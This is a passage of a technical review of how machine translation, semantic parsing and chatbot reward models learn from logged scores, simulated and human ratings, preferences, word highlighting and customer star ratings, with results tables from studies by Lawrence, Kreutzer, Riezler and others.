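Lawrence and colleagues tested both evaluation and learning on logged translations. They adapted a German–English system to TED talks and a French–English system to news commentary. For evaluation, they randomly sampled translations of 10,000 sentences from the unadapted system and logged a BLEU score for each. They used this log to estimate the BLEU score of the reference-tuned system, then compared the estimate with the true score. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

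| Estimator | Average error on talks (standard deviation) | Average error on news (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | +4.00 (0.64) | −7.78 (0.97) |
| Doubly robust | +7.98 (3.83) | +6.63 (4.13) |
| Doubly robust, tuned coefficient | +6.07 (2.06) | +0.95 (2.33) |

On the test sets, the reference-tuned system was only 2.8 BLEU points better than the unadapted one in both domains. An operator who ignored the log and guessed the two systems were equally good would have been wrong by roughly that much. Five of the six average errors are larger. The sixth is 0.95, but the individual estimates varied so much that an estimate from a single log would typically have been off by about 2.5 points.

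Random variation between draws was not the main cause of these errors, since the average error for self-normalised IPS was six to eight times the standard deviation between runs. A fixed adjustment would not have helped, because the same estimator was too high on talks and too low on news. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the doubly robust overestimates to their reward model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), which tended to predict scores that were too high. The weighted correction should remove such an error on average if the log covers the new system's outputs well, so it evidently did too little here. They conclude that standard off-policy evaluation is applicable to statistical translation with randomised logs, but their figures hardly support using it to choose between systems a few points apart.

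### Learning from the top translation

The unadapted system translated all the training sentences, 122,000 from talks and 30,000 from news, and Lawrence and colleagues logged only its top translation of each. For comparison, they also made randomised logs of the same sentences. They trained on the log of top translations with the reweighted objective and the two doubly controlled ones, and on the randomised logs with the corresponding importance-weighted estimators. The table gives the gains in BLEU points on the test sets.

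| Training method | Talks, top translation | Talks, randomised | News, top translation | News, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| With reward model, $c = 1$ | 1.41 | 2.04 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| With reward model, tuned $c$ | 2.02 | 2.09 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| Tuning on the references | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The best method for deterministic logs gained 2.02 of a possible 2.82 points on talks, or 72%, and 40% of the possible gain on news. Randomising the log made a significant difference in only one of the six comparisons, on talks with $c = 1$. Tuning the coefficient $c$ removed that difference. The tuned value averaged 1.35 on talks because the real scores differed more than the reward model predicted, so the tuned objective enlarged the predicted differences. On news $c$ never exceeded 1.14, and tuning it made no significant difference.

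The learning problem was much smaller than it would be for a neural translator, which has millions of parameters. The statistical system ranked its candidates by 12 features for talks and 14 for news, so the learner adjusted only about a dozen weights. The logs contained about 10,000 scores per weight for talks and 2,000 for news. The reweighting is also harder to apply to neural systems because it requires the current probability of every output in the log. Lawrence and colleagues warned that this would take too much memory, and later neural experiments reweighted within small batches instead.

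Lawrence and colleagues also used reference translations to choose the learning rate, the batch size and when to stop training. They based these choices on BLEU scores on separate validation sentences, 3,000 for talks and 1,000 for news. This guards against the degenerate solutions that the objectives allow, but an operator would have to pay for those references or for new judgements. With only a dozen weights to set, the operator might do nearly as well by tuning the system directly on the validation references, but Lawrence and colleagues did not make that comparison.

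### Why learning tolerated the errors

Learning succeeded in the same two domains where evaluation was off by several points. One reason is that overstating the value of every nearby policy by six points does not change the direction of improvement.

The learner also started from the logging policy and moved away from it in small steps, using the validation set to detect when further steps stopped helping. The estimators had to predict the score of a different system directly, without such a check. The learner's log contained 12 times as many sentences from talks as the estimators' log. Because of these differences, the experiment does not isolate the cause of the contrast. In practice, an operator may be able to improve a system from an old log but still need new judgements to find out how good it has become.

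### Coarse, noisy and skewed ratings

Other simulations used online learning, in which the system updates itself after each score. Because every score is for an output of the current policy, the learner needs no importance weights and does not depend on an old system's coverage. The advantage was large in the simulated part of *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where unlimited online scores raised a neural system from 27.0 to 32.5 BLEU, while a log of 800 scored translations raised it only to 27.5. Online results therefore don't show that learning from a log works, but they can show how much the quality of the ratings matters.

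Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, simulated human ratings by distorting BLEU scores. They trained neural systems to translate talks from German and Chinese into English, with about 165,000 scored sentences per language. A second network predicted the expected score from the words written so far, and the learner used this prediction as a baseline.

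With undistorted scores, the average sentence score of the translations drawn during training rose by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. On unseen test sentences, BLEU rose by 1.8 and 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 when the same systems trained on references. This comparison understates the value of references, because the systems had already seen over 95% of the training sentences with their references and had little left to learn from them.

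To imitate coarse rating scales, the researchers rounded each score to a fixed number of levels. Six or more levels worked as well as continuous scores. Fewer levels reduced the gain, but even rounding to 0 or 1 improved the average sentence score by at least a point.

Noise in the ratings did more harm. The researchers modelled it on crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, in which an individual could easily give anywhere from 20 to 80 out of 100 to a translation whose average rating was 50. The noise did no harm at a fifth of the human variance, but it reduced the gain by about 30% at the full variance. The gain fell quickly when the ratings were even noisier, though the systems still improved on their starting point.

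To simulate skew, they raised each score $s$ to a power $\rho$, which makes ratings harsher if $\rho$ is above 1 and more lenient if below 1. Most settings preserved at least 90% of the gain. Only the harshest setting, $\rho = 4$, reduced it substantially, by up to 35% for Chinese. At that setting a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, so mediocre and terrible translations get almost the same score.

These results are encouraging for the kinds of error the experiment included. The simulated noise was independent for each rating and averaged out to the true score, so more ratings could overcome it. The skew never changed which of two translations scored higher. Real raters may share a mistaken preference, for example for a fluent sentence that changes the meaning, and more ratings would then reinforce the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that real noise, unlike theirs, probably depends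 on the input. The experiment also used a generous number of ratings. At $0.15 each, the price paid to crowd workers for judging a summary, 165,000 ratings would cost about $25,000.

### The 2017 shared task

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a public competition in online learning organised by Amazon and Heidelberg University. Participants started with systems trained on general text, mostly news, and connected them to a server that supplied about 1.3 million German product descriptions, one at a time. After each translation, the server returned a sentence-level BLEU score but never revealed the reference.

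The references came from real post-edited product descriptions, which made the scores erratic. Editors had expanded abbreviations, removed details and rewritten phrases to suit the shop's customers. About half of the pairs came from English–German translation with the direction reversed, so some references were badly written English source texts. A correct, literal translation could therefore receive a low score. About 4% of the German sentences also had more than one English reference, so the same translation could receive different scores when its source sentence was repeated. This made the scores more like real, inconsistent feedback than a single clean reference would, although a translation's score against a given reference was always the same.

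The main measure was the total score over the whole sequence. Divided by the number of sentences and put on a scale from 0 to 100, the totals give these approximate averages:

| System | Learned from the scores? | Average sentence score |
|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, neural, retrained on similar general text | No | 19.1 |
| Neural, online learning | Yes | 18.3 |
| Statistical, fixed | No | 17.7 |
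| Statistical, best online learner | Yes | 17.4 |
| Neural, fixed | No | 17.1 |
| Neural, online learning with a baseline | Yes | 16.4 |

The winning system, from the University of Maryland, was essentially static. The team had selected the sentences in the general training data that were most similar to the German product descriptions and retrained on those. The best online learner beat its own fixed version by 1.2 points, but all three statistical learners scored below their own fixed versions. Theory and earlier experiments supported subtracting a baseline, but doing so lowered the neural learner's total.

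A total over the whole sequence penalises learners for their early mistakes and for the exploration they need. Sokolov and colleagues therefore also inserted a fixed set of 4,000 sentences at regular intervals to track progress. The best online learners caught up with the static systems on this set in average sentence score, but the static systems stayed ahead throughout in BLEU computed over the whole set at once. Some learners' BLEU even fell while their sentence scores were still rising. The learners were optimising the sentence score, so training could improve it while worsening another version of the same metric, computed against the same references.

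A neural system trained on the hidden references averaged about 60. The same references were used for scoring, so this figure partly measures memorisation and probably overstates the room for improvement, which seems large.

### Whether the gains come from the rewards

A rise in BLEU after training does not prove that the system learned from the scores. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a neural system online with a BLEU-based reward and raised its BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, BLEU reached 30.72. A constant reward should change nothing on average, but most individual updates raise the probability of tokens that were already likely. They suspected that this sharpening of the distribution explained much of the gain in both cases.

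Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. When the systems had already trained on talks, further training on scored talks gained at most about half a BLEU point, which left little room for any reward to matter. When a system built from general text had to adapt to talks, the result was different:

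| Training on talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4 |
| Constant reward | 20.4 |
| BLEU reward, one output per sentence | 22.6 |
| BLEU reward minus the running average | 24.5 |
| BLEU reward, five outputs per sentence | 27.1 |
| References | 29.4 |

The rewards clearly mattered here, since subtracting the average reward, which lets the learner move away from bad translations, nearly doubled the gain. The largest gain required five scores for each sentence, which are easy to compute with a formula but impractical to collect from users of a translation service.

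The logged-data experiments of Lawrence and colleagues had no constant-reward control, but their objectives are less vulnerable to this objection. The reweighted objective is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it gives all policies the same score if every reward is the same. The doubly controlled objectives are constant too, provided the reward model predicts that reward for every translation. The gains in those experiments must therefore have come from differences between the rewards.

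### The same formula as rater and examiner

Most of these experiments used BLEU both to compute the rewards and to evaluate the result. A gain shows that the algorithm can learn from a consistent signal, and a failure under such favourable conditions is a strong warning that it may also fail with human feedback. Neither outcome shows whether people would give such a consistent signal. Readers have no reference translation to compare with, may care about different errors, and may rate the product or the website instead of the translation. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018), the predictions of reward models fitted to eBay data had a correlation of 0.88 with simulated scores but only 0.12 with customers' star ratings.

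## Controlled studies with recruited raters

Unlike a formula such as BLEU, recruited raters are as inconsistent as other people. But researchers have more control over them than over the customers of a live service, because they can choose what the raters read, give them instructions and show them the same text twice.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had university students fluent in German and English judge 800 English translations of sentences from TED talks. The translations formed 400 pairs, each with one from a general-purpose neural system and one from a version that had also trained on talks. The researchers had picked pairs of similar length in which one translation matched the reference translation much better than the other. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time,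 from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and fourteen compared the pairs, all without seeing a reference. A quarter of the items appeared twice so that the researchers could check each student's consistency.

### How far raters agree

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same translation, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two scores picked at random from the whole set. If $D_o$ is 1.0 and $D_e$ is 1.3, alpha is 0.23. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two scores for the same translation differ as much, on average, as two picked at random. It is roughly the share of a single rating's variance that comes from the translation, and the rest comes from the rater.

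| Agreement (alpha) | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Between all raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Between self-consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Between a rater's first and second judgement | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The students agreed with each other no better when comparing two translations than when rating one, although many researchers expect comparisons to be more reliable and the study used pairs that should have been easy to tell apart. The students found comparing slightly easier. They also repeated their own comparisons somewhat more consistently than their own ratings, but with so few raters that difference could be due to chance. Those who rated single translations struggled to weigh different kinds of error, especially in long sentences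 with a few serious mistakes. Those who compared pairs struggled when the two translations were similar, or similarly bad.

Standardising a score means subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which removes the difference between strict and lenient raters. The third row of the table includes only raters who mostly gave the same judgement when they saw an item again. This is a fair test because it does not select raters for agreeing with one another. Both remedies require many judgements from each person, and the second also requires repeated items, so neither works for a customer who leaves a single star rating.

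An alpha of 0.23 is low but not unusual. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used texts from 14 research papers, crowd workers' agreement with the papers' human coders averaged 0.20, while language models' averaged 0.33. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five paid annotators compare each pair of chatbot answers. Their agreement was 0.49 on weighted Cohen's kappa, a related measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. Removing disagreement from a dataset necessarily raises agreement, so the higher figure is weak evidence of the annotators' reliability.

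The other remedy for disagreement is to average several raters' scores. If single ratings have reliability $\alpha$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability $k\alpha/(1+(k-1)\alpha)$, which is 0.86 for 16 raters and $\alpha = 0.28$. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler trained on such averages, so their 800 rewards may be based on as many as 16,000 ratings. A log of 800 single ratings from users would be far noisier.

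### Learning from 800 rated translations

The researchers then used the judgements to adapt the general-purpose system to talks. In the direct method, they trained the system on the logged translations and their average ratings, applying the reweighted objective for deterministic logs within small batches. In the indirect method, they fitted a reward model to the ratings or the preferences, then used it to score new translations from the system as it trained. For comparison, they repeated both methods with scores computed from the hidden references. The table gives BLEU on unseen talks.

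| Training method | Human judgements | Scores from references |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly from the log | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to preferences | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| A true score for every new translation | Not tested | 32.5 |

Human judgements worked almost as well as computed scores in every comparison. Disagreement between raters therefore did very little harm here once their judgements were averaged over many raters, and the main limit was the shortage of judged translations. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters left the result at 28.1.

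The reward model more than doubled the gain from the ratings, from 0.5 to 1.1 points. Direct training can only change the probabilities of the 800 logged translations, few enough for a neural system with millions of parameters to memorise quickly. It also gives the system little chance to learn which of several translations of the same sentence is best. The reward model can score as many new translations as training requires, so the system drew five for each sentence and could shift probability towards the better ones.

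The predicted rewards did not have to be very accurate. On held-out translations, their rank correlation with the number of edits needed to reach the reference was only −0.22, where −1 would be perfect. The researchers made the system favour its more probable words when it sampled translations, to keep its outputs close to those the reward model could evaluate. They also supplemented the human judgements with 90,000 translations of general text, scored against references, and drew about 80% of the reward model's training examples from these. The results do not show how much of the gain came from this extra data rather than from the 800 human judgements.

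The experiment was easier than real use in two ways. Half of the judged translations came from a system trained on references for talks, and an operator who needs ratings would probably not have such references. The researchers also used references to select pairs with a clear difference in quality. The gain is still notable, because training on all of the references for talks, about 153,000 sentences, would have added at most 7 points.

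### Ratings or preferences

In this study, ratings produced the better reward model. Its rank correlation was −0.22, compared with −0.13 for the model fitted to preferences, and the translation system trained with it gained 0.3 BLEU points more. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler attribute this to the greater reliability of standardised ratings. But the rating-based model was also trained on more data: 800 scored items, compared with 400 pairs, and probably more than twice as many individual judgements. Simulated ratings also beat simulated preferences, even though neither contained any rater noise. However, the simulated preferences contained very little information, because the formula that generated them gave a translation only a 52.5% chance of winning if its BLEU score was 10 points higher than the other's.

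Wang and colleagues at Nvidia made a better-matched comparison using chatbot answers. For each prompt, annotators rated two answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They trained reward models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that require picking the better of two answers.

| Reward model fitted to | Accuracy on RewardBench |
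|---|---|
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting more | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with their strength | 93.7% |

The advantage of ratings nearly disappears once the preference model takes the strength of each preference into account. Ratings and preferences also complement each other. The difference between two answers' ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, but annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. However, when the researchers trained a chatbot directly on the preferences with DPO, taking strength into account made almost no difference to its scores on automatic benchmarks.

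Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that preferences without strengths cannot always identify the best system. Suppose two chatbots differ on only two prompts. The first avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second has better spelling on the other. The log contains one win for each. The log would be the same if the spelling mattered more than the medical error, so an algorithm that uses only wins must choose the wrong chatbot in one of the two cases. The Bradley–Terry model does not solve this, because it estimates strength from how often people choose an answer. Nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice and correct spelling to an obvious mistake, so the model would estimate similar strengths for both preferences.

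Researchers asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, collecting more than 25,000 amounts. Annotators said each judgement took 6–10% longer than a plain preference. In one test, annotators also said which of two simple systems, differing on only three prompts, they preferred overall. Training on the amounts chose the preferred system 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain preferences. In ordinary chatbot training, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (52% and 51%). When the researchers weighted each answer by the amount, the figures were 57% and 53%. Training on plain preferences did better on style. Because no money changed hands, the amounts measure only what people say an improvement is worth.

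A five-point rating has some of the same weakness, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats graded preferences as ordered categories and learns from the data how large a difference in score separates one grade from the next. Reward models trained this way did better across several benchmarks than those trained with earlier adjustments to the Bradley–Terry model.

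The 2018 finding that models learn more from ratings than from preferences has therefore not held as a general rule. Later work supports recording how much better one output is than another and using this information in training. Comparisons can still cost less to collect. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than having annotators mark and classify every error. For logs from a live service, ratings are often the only option, because a user who sees one output has nothing to compare it with.

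### Judging parts of an output

Ratings and preferences both leave the credit assignment problem to the learner. Raters can reduce it by judging parts of an output separately.

Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, collected feedback from recruited raters for semantic parsing, which turns a question into a query that a database can run. They used OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain. Few people can read the OpenStreetMap query language, and checking an answer is often no easier than reading the query. To confirm the answer to "How many hotels are there in Paris?", a rater would have to count the 951 hotels in the database.

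The researchers wrote a program that turns each query into a short form with statements for the rater to answer yes or no. For the hotel question, the statements are that the town is Paris, that the user is looking for hotels, and that the question asks for a number. Five other kinds of statement cover reference points, distances, compass directions and restrictions such as "closest". The rater can also read a description of any unfamiliar map label. Nine recruited users judged 995 queries, one user per query, as in a real log. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, or about four and a half hours in total, and spent less than 10 seconds on nearly three-quarters of the queries.

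Each statement corresponds to particular tokens in the query, so every token $j$ of query $i$ can receive its own reward $r_{ij}$, which is 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong. The parser then maximises

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{T}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} r_{ij}\,\log\pi(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i1}, \dots, y_{i,j-1})$$

This is ordinary training on references, except that the parser ignores the tokens judged wrong. It can therefore learn from the 464 queries with at least one error. If a single mistake reduced the reward for the whole query to zero, it could learn almost nothing from them. Memorising the log also does less harm than with whole-output ratings, because the parser memorises only the parts that people approved.

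Lawrence and Riezler also wanted to use the reweighted objective, but recomputing its denominator after every batch of 80 queries would have added about five and a half hours to each pass through the larger of their two logs. Their one-step-late method recomputes it only occasionally, using saved parameters $\theta'$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OSL}} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i\,\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_{\theta'}(y_k \mid x_k)}$$

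Here $m$ is the batch size and $n$ is the log size. Lawrence and Riezler acknowledge that this gives up the formal justification for reweighting. The denominator is constant between recomputations, so it changes the size of each training step but not its direction. The original reweighted objective lowers the probability of outputs with below-average rewards, but the one-step-late version no longer does. Consistent with this, computing the denominator only once, at the start, made no difference to the results, while recomputing it four times per pass helped slightly.

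The researchers first trained a parser on 2,000 questions with correct queries, then improved it with the human judgements. They also simulated feedback on 22,765 queries by comparing each with the correct query. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of questions the parser answers correctly with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Training method | 995 queries judged by people | 22,765 queries with simulated feedback |
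|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary training on the fully correct queries | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| One reward per query | 58.0 | 61.8 |
| One reward per query, one-step-late | 58.0 | 62.9 |
| One reward per token | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| One reward per token, one-step-late | 58.4 | 64.4 |

The best method gained 1.0 point from the human judgements and 7.0 from the simulated ones. It beat ordinary training on the fully correct queries by 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively. All of these differences were significant, but ordinary training still achieved most of the gain in the large log with simulated judgements. About 90% of the errors that the human feedback corrected were wrong map labels. For example, the parser learned to search for a florist under "shop: florist" instead of "landuse: retail".

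In a follow-up paper on the same experiments, *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* (2018), Lawrence and Riezler propose showing the form to ordinary users of the service. If the parser searches for restaurants when someone asks about hotels, the user normally sees only a number and has no reason to doubt it. With the form, the user can spot the mistake, and the parser could then offer its next-best query without the rejected statement or let the user choose the right value from a list. Users would have their own reason to give careful feedback, although the researchers did not test this.

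#### Marking good and bad words in translations

Translations do not divide easily into yes-or-no statements, but raters can highlight words in them. In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018) simulated users who highlight a correct part of a translation. They treated the longest sequence of words shared by the translation and its reference as the highlighted part, and trained only on those words.

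| Training on new text | German–English news (BLEU) | English–Spanish shopping (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| The system's own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best use of one score per sentence | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlighted words | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| References | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Nearly half of the improvement came from training on the system's own translations without any feedback, so such experiments need to include that training as a comparison. Highlighting added a further 0.9 and 3.2 points, much more than sentence scores did. It required highlights in the translations of up to 800,000 German and 1.5 million English sentences, far more than recruited raters could provide.

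BLEU hardly changed when the simulated users failed to highlight a quarter of the correct words. False highlights did more harm, and when a quarter of the highlighted words were wrong, the improvement over training without feedback fell by half for Spanish and almost disappeared for German.

Petrushkov and colleagues expected highlighting to be more intuitive than rating and to vary less between people. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) tested a similar task with ten people, mostly student translators, who either marked the errors in German translations of talks or corrected them. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, a difference of 42 seconds. But agreement between participants (alpha) was only 0.20 for marking, compared with 0.54 for correcting. These figures measure agreement only on how much of each sentence people marked or changed,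 so agreement on the exact words may have been lower.

Part of the problem is that a rater cannot mark a missing word or a wrong word order. People also seem to apply different standards in the two tasks. They left 26% of translations unmarked, but when correcting they left only 0.3% unchanged and often rewrote sentences that were already good. Despite the disagreement, both kinds of feedback improved the translation system. Training on markings worked better when it lowered the probability of the words marked as wrong as well as raising that of the others.

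Crowd workers may find marking even harder. Chaganty and colleagues found that workers could not reliably highlight language errors in summaries. Highlighting the passage that supported an answer to a question, however, made their judgements of that answer much better. The parsing form succeeded for a similar reason, since people had to check specific facts instead of searching a text for faults.

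### Combining human judgements with automatic scores

An operator who has people judge the new system's own outputs can still save money by combining their judgements with automatic scores. Chaganty and colleagues measured the saving with 10,000 crowd judgements of summaries and of answers to questions. They used automatic metrics, such as the word-overlap score ROUGE, as control variates:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{cv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - c\,g_i\big)$$

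Here $g_i$ is the metric's score for output $i$, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over all the system's outputs, and $c$ is the covariance of $g_i$ with the human judgements. As in prediction-powered inference, the metric must also score many outputs that nobody has judged.

The variance of this estimate is $\big(\sigma_f^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_a^2\big)/n$. In this formula, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance in quality between outputs, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance between raters of the same output, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and the average judgement of each output. The metric reduces the first part of the variance but not the second. Dividing the variance of a plain average by this one gives the data efficiency, the factor by which the metric reduces the number of judgements needed:

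$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

The share of judgements saved is $1 - 1/\mathrm{DE}$, which equals $\rho^2/(1+\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1+\gamma)$ is the share of a rating's variance that comes from the text, which is approximately Krippendorff's alpha, so the saving is about $\alpha\rho^2$. Even a perfect metric can therefore save at most a share of about $\alpha$ of the judgements. The table gives this saving for two of the tasks Chaganty and colleagues measured and for the translation ratings with an alpha of 0.23.

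| What people judge | $\gamma$ | Weak metric ($\rho = 0.3$) | Strong metric ($\rho = 0.8$) | Perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits needed to repair a summary | 0.36 | 7% | 47% | 74% |
| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 4.5% | 32% | 50% |
| Quality of a translation, students | 3.3 | 2% | 15% | 23% |

The actual savings were 7% to 13%. The correlations were mostly low to moderate, in part because the metrics gave many good answers low scores. More than half of the distinct answers to questions were correct but had a ROUGE score below 0.5, often because they used different words from the reference.

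Chaganty and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator using the same judgements and metric can have lower variance in the worst case, which occurs when quality and metric scores are jointly normal. The metric then provides no information about quality beyond the linear relationship that the estimator already uses. The remaining variation is normally distributed noise around an unknown average, and no unbiased estimator of such an average has lower variance than the plain mean. Under other assumptions, an estimator could improve on this by accepting some bias, modelling the habits of individual raters, or choosing which outputs to have judged based on how uncertain their metric scores are.

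Within this framework, an operator can reduce the cost only by using a better metric or by asking a question that gets less noisy answers. Asking crowd workers to edit summaries instead of rating their overall quality reduced $\gamma$ from 1.00 to 0.36, but each edit cost $0.40 and each rating $0.15. If the gap between two systems is equally large relative to $\sigma_f$ for both tasks, editing requires about a third fewer judgements but costs almost twice as much in total. It is a better choice when the edits have another use, such as training the system.

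#### What newer automatic judges save

Language-model judges have not increased the saving as much as might be expected. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) applied the same estimator to comparisons between chatbots in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*. Their saving is the squared correlation between the judge's preferences and individual human votes, which again equals $\alpha\rho^2$. They measured it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two chatbots, and on the smaller MT Bench dataset.

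| Automatic judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, a reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork, after training on votes about other chatbots | 24.8% | 12.6% |

GPT-4 saved about as much as the best word-overlap metrics had in 2018, although the tasks differ. A saving of 12.2% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.35 with a single vote, and noise in the votes limits this correlation however good the judge is. In the text-coding results from 2026, an alpha of 0.33 between language models and human coders would correspond to a similar saving, about 11%, if both spread their labels in the same way.

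The fine-tuned Skywork model is more relevant to anyone with logged feedback because it learns from old votes. For each chatbot, Zhou and colleagues trained the model only on votes about the other chatbots, then used it to help evaluate the one left out. This training doubled or tripled the reduction in new votes needed. Telling a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 4,900 human comparisons without a model judge, 4,300 with GPT-4 and 3,700 with the fine-tuned model. Old votes helped less on MT Bench, which has about a tenth as many. The method also lets an operator predict the reduction from a small sample of votes before collecting the rest.

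How the operator combines the two sources also matters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. People label some answers to measure how often the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and the operator uses these two rates to correct the judge's overall score. Only in some situations does the corrected score have a lower variance than a plain average of the human labels. Suppose half of a system's answers are right and the judge has scored a very large number of them. If the judge is correct 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers, the correction needs 44% fewer human labels than the plain average. If it is correct 80% of the time, the correction needs 78% more. With labels on a random sample of answers, the control-variate estimator would need 64% fewer labels than the plain average in the first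 case and 36% fewer in the second.

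## Logs from services in use: customer feedback and users who choose their system

Recruited raters read what researchers give them and answer a set question, whereas people use a live service to buy something or get work done. Most of these users never rate anything, those who do may be rating something other than the text, and some have chosen the system that wrote it.

### Star ratings on eBay

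In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues trained neural translators on feedback that eBay had logged from its customers. The site translated English product titles into Spanish. A customer who held the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and was invited to rate the translation out of five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. A third of the titles had more than one rating, and the researchers averaged these. Half of all titles had a rating of five stars.

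To check the customers' ratings, three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations. Their average ratings were essentially uncorrelated with the customers' (−0.05). The experts hardly agreed with one another either, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. Kappa has the same scale as the alpha used for the student raters but is stricter, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement. Most titles are also strings of keywords, which are hard to judge as language. Noise in the experts' ratings would weaken a real correlation with the customers' ratings, but with 1,000 titles it should not hide one completely.

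In an easier task, three other experts saw 2,000 customer ratings and said whether they agreed with each. Their kappa was 0.45, and the majority accepted only 42% of the ratings, mostly high ones. Among the low ratings, customers gave one star to the title of a packet of bean seeds that experts rated 4.66 on average. The translation had split the name of the variety, Purple King, an error that might matter more to a gardener than to a linguist. Other customers may have been rating the picture, the product or the delivery rather than the translation.

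The researchers started from a translator that had never trained on product titles. The logged translations came from eBay's own production system.

| Training on the star-rated log | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| Reweighted objective, real ratings | 28.19 |
| Reweighted objective, shuffled ratings | 28.19 |
| Doubly controlled objective, real ratings | 28.41 |
| Imitation of all logged translations | 34.47 |
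| Imitation of five-star translations only | 34.35 |
| Imitation of a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

The first two objectives, designed for deterministic logs, produced no improvement. Shuffling the ratings, so that each belonged to a random translation, did not change the result. The doubly controlled objective raised the customer rating that its reward model predicted by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But the reward model overrated badly flawed translations, and the edits needed per 100 words rose from 58 to 64.

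Imitation, which treats the logged translations as references and rewards the new system for resembling them, gained six BLEU points. The method works just as well on a log without ratings, so the gain is not evidence that the feedback was useful. The production system's translations evidently used the vocabulary and conventions of product titles, and the new system learned these by copying. Keeping only the five-star translations was no better than keeping all of them, and the small differences between the three imitation runs were not significant. The reweighted objective learns only from differences between ratings, so it could not benefit from copying in this way.

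#### Finding the fault

The failure could come from the ratings or from the learning method. Kreutzer and colleagues ran simulations that help separate the two. They had the starting system translate 62,162 product titles for which eBay had reference translations, and used sentence-level BLEU scores as rewards.

| Training on product titles with computed scores | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
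| Reweighted objective, shuffled scores | 28.20 |
| Reweighted objective | 30.19 |
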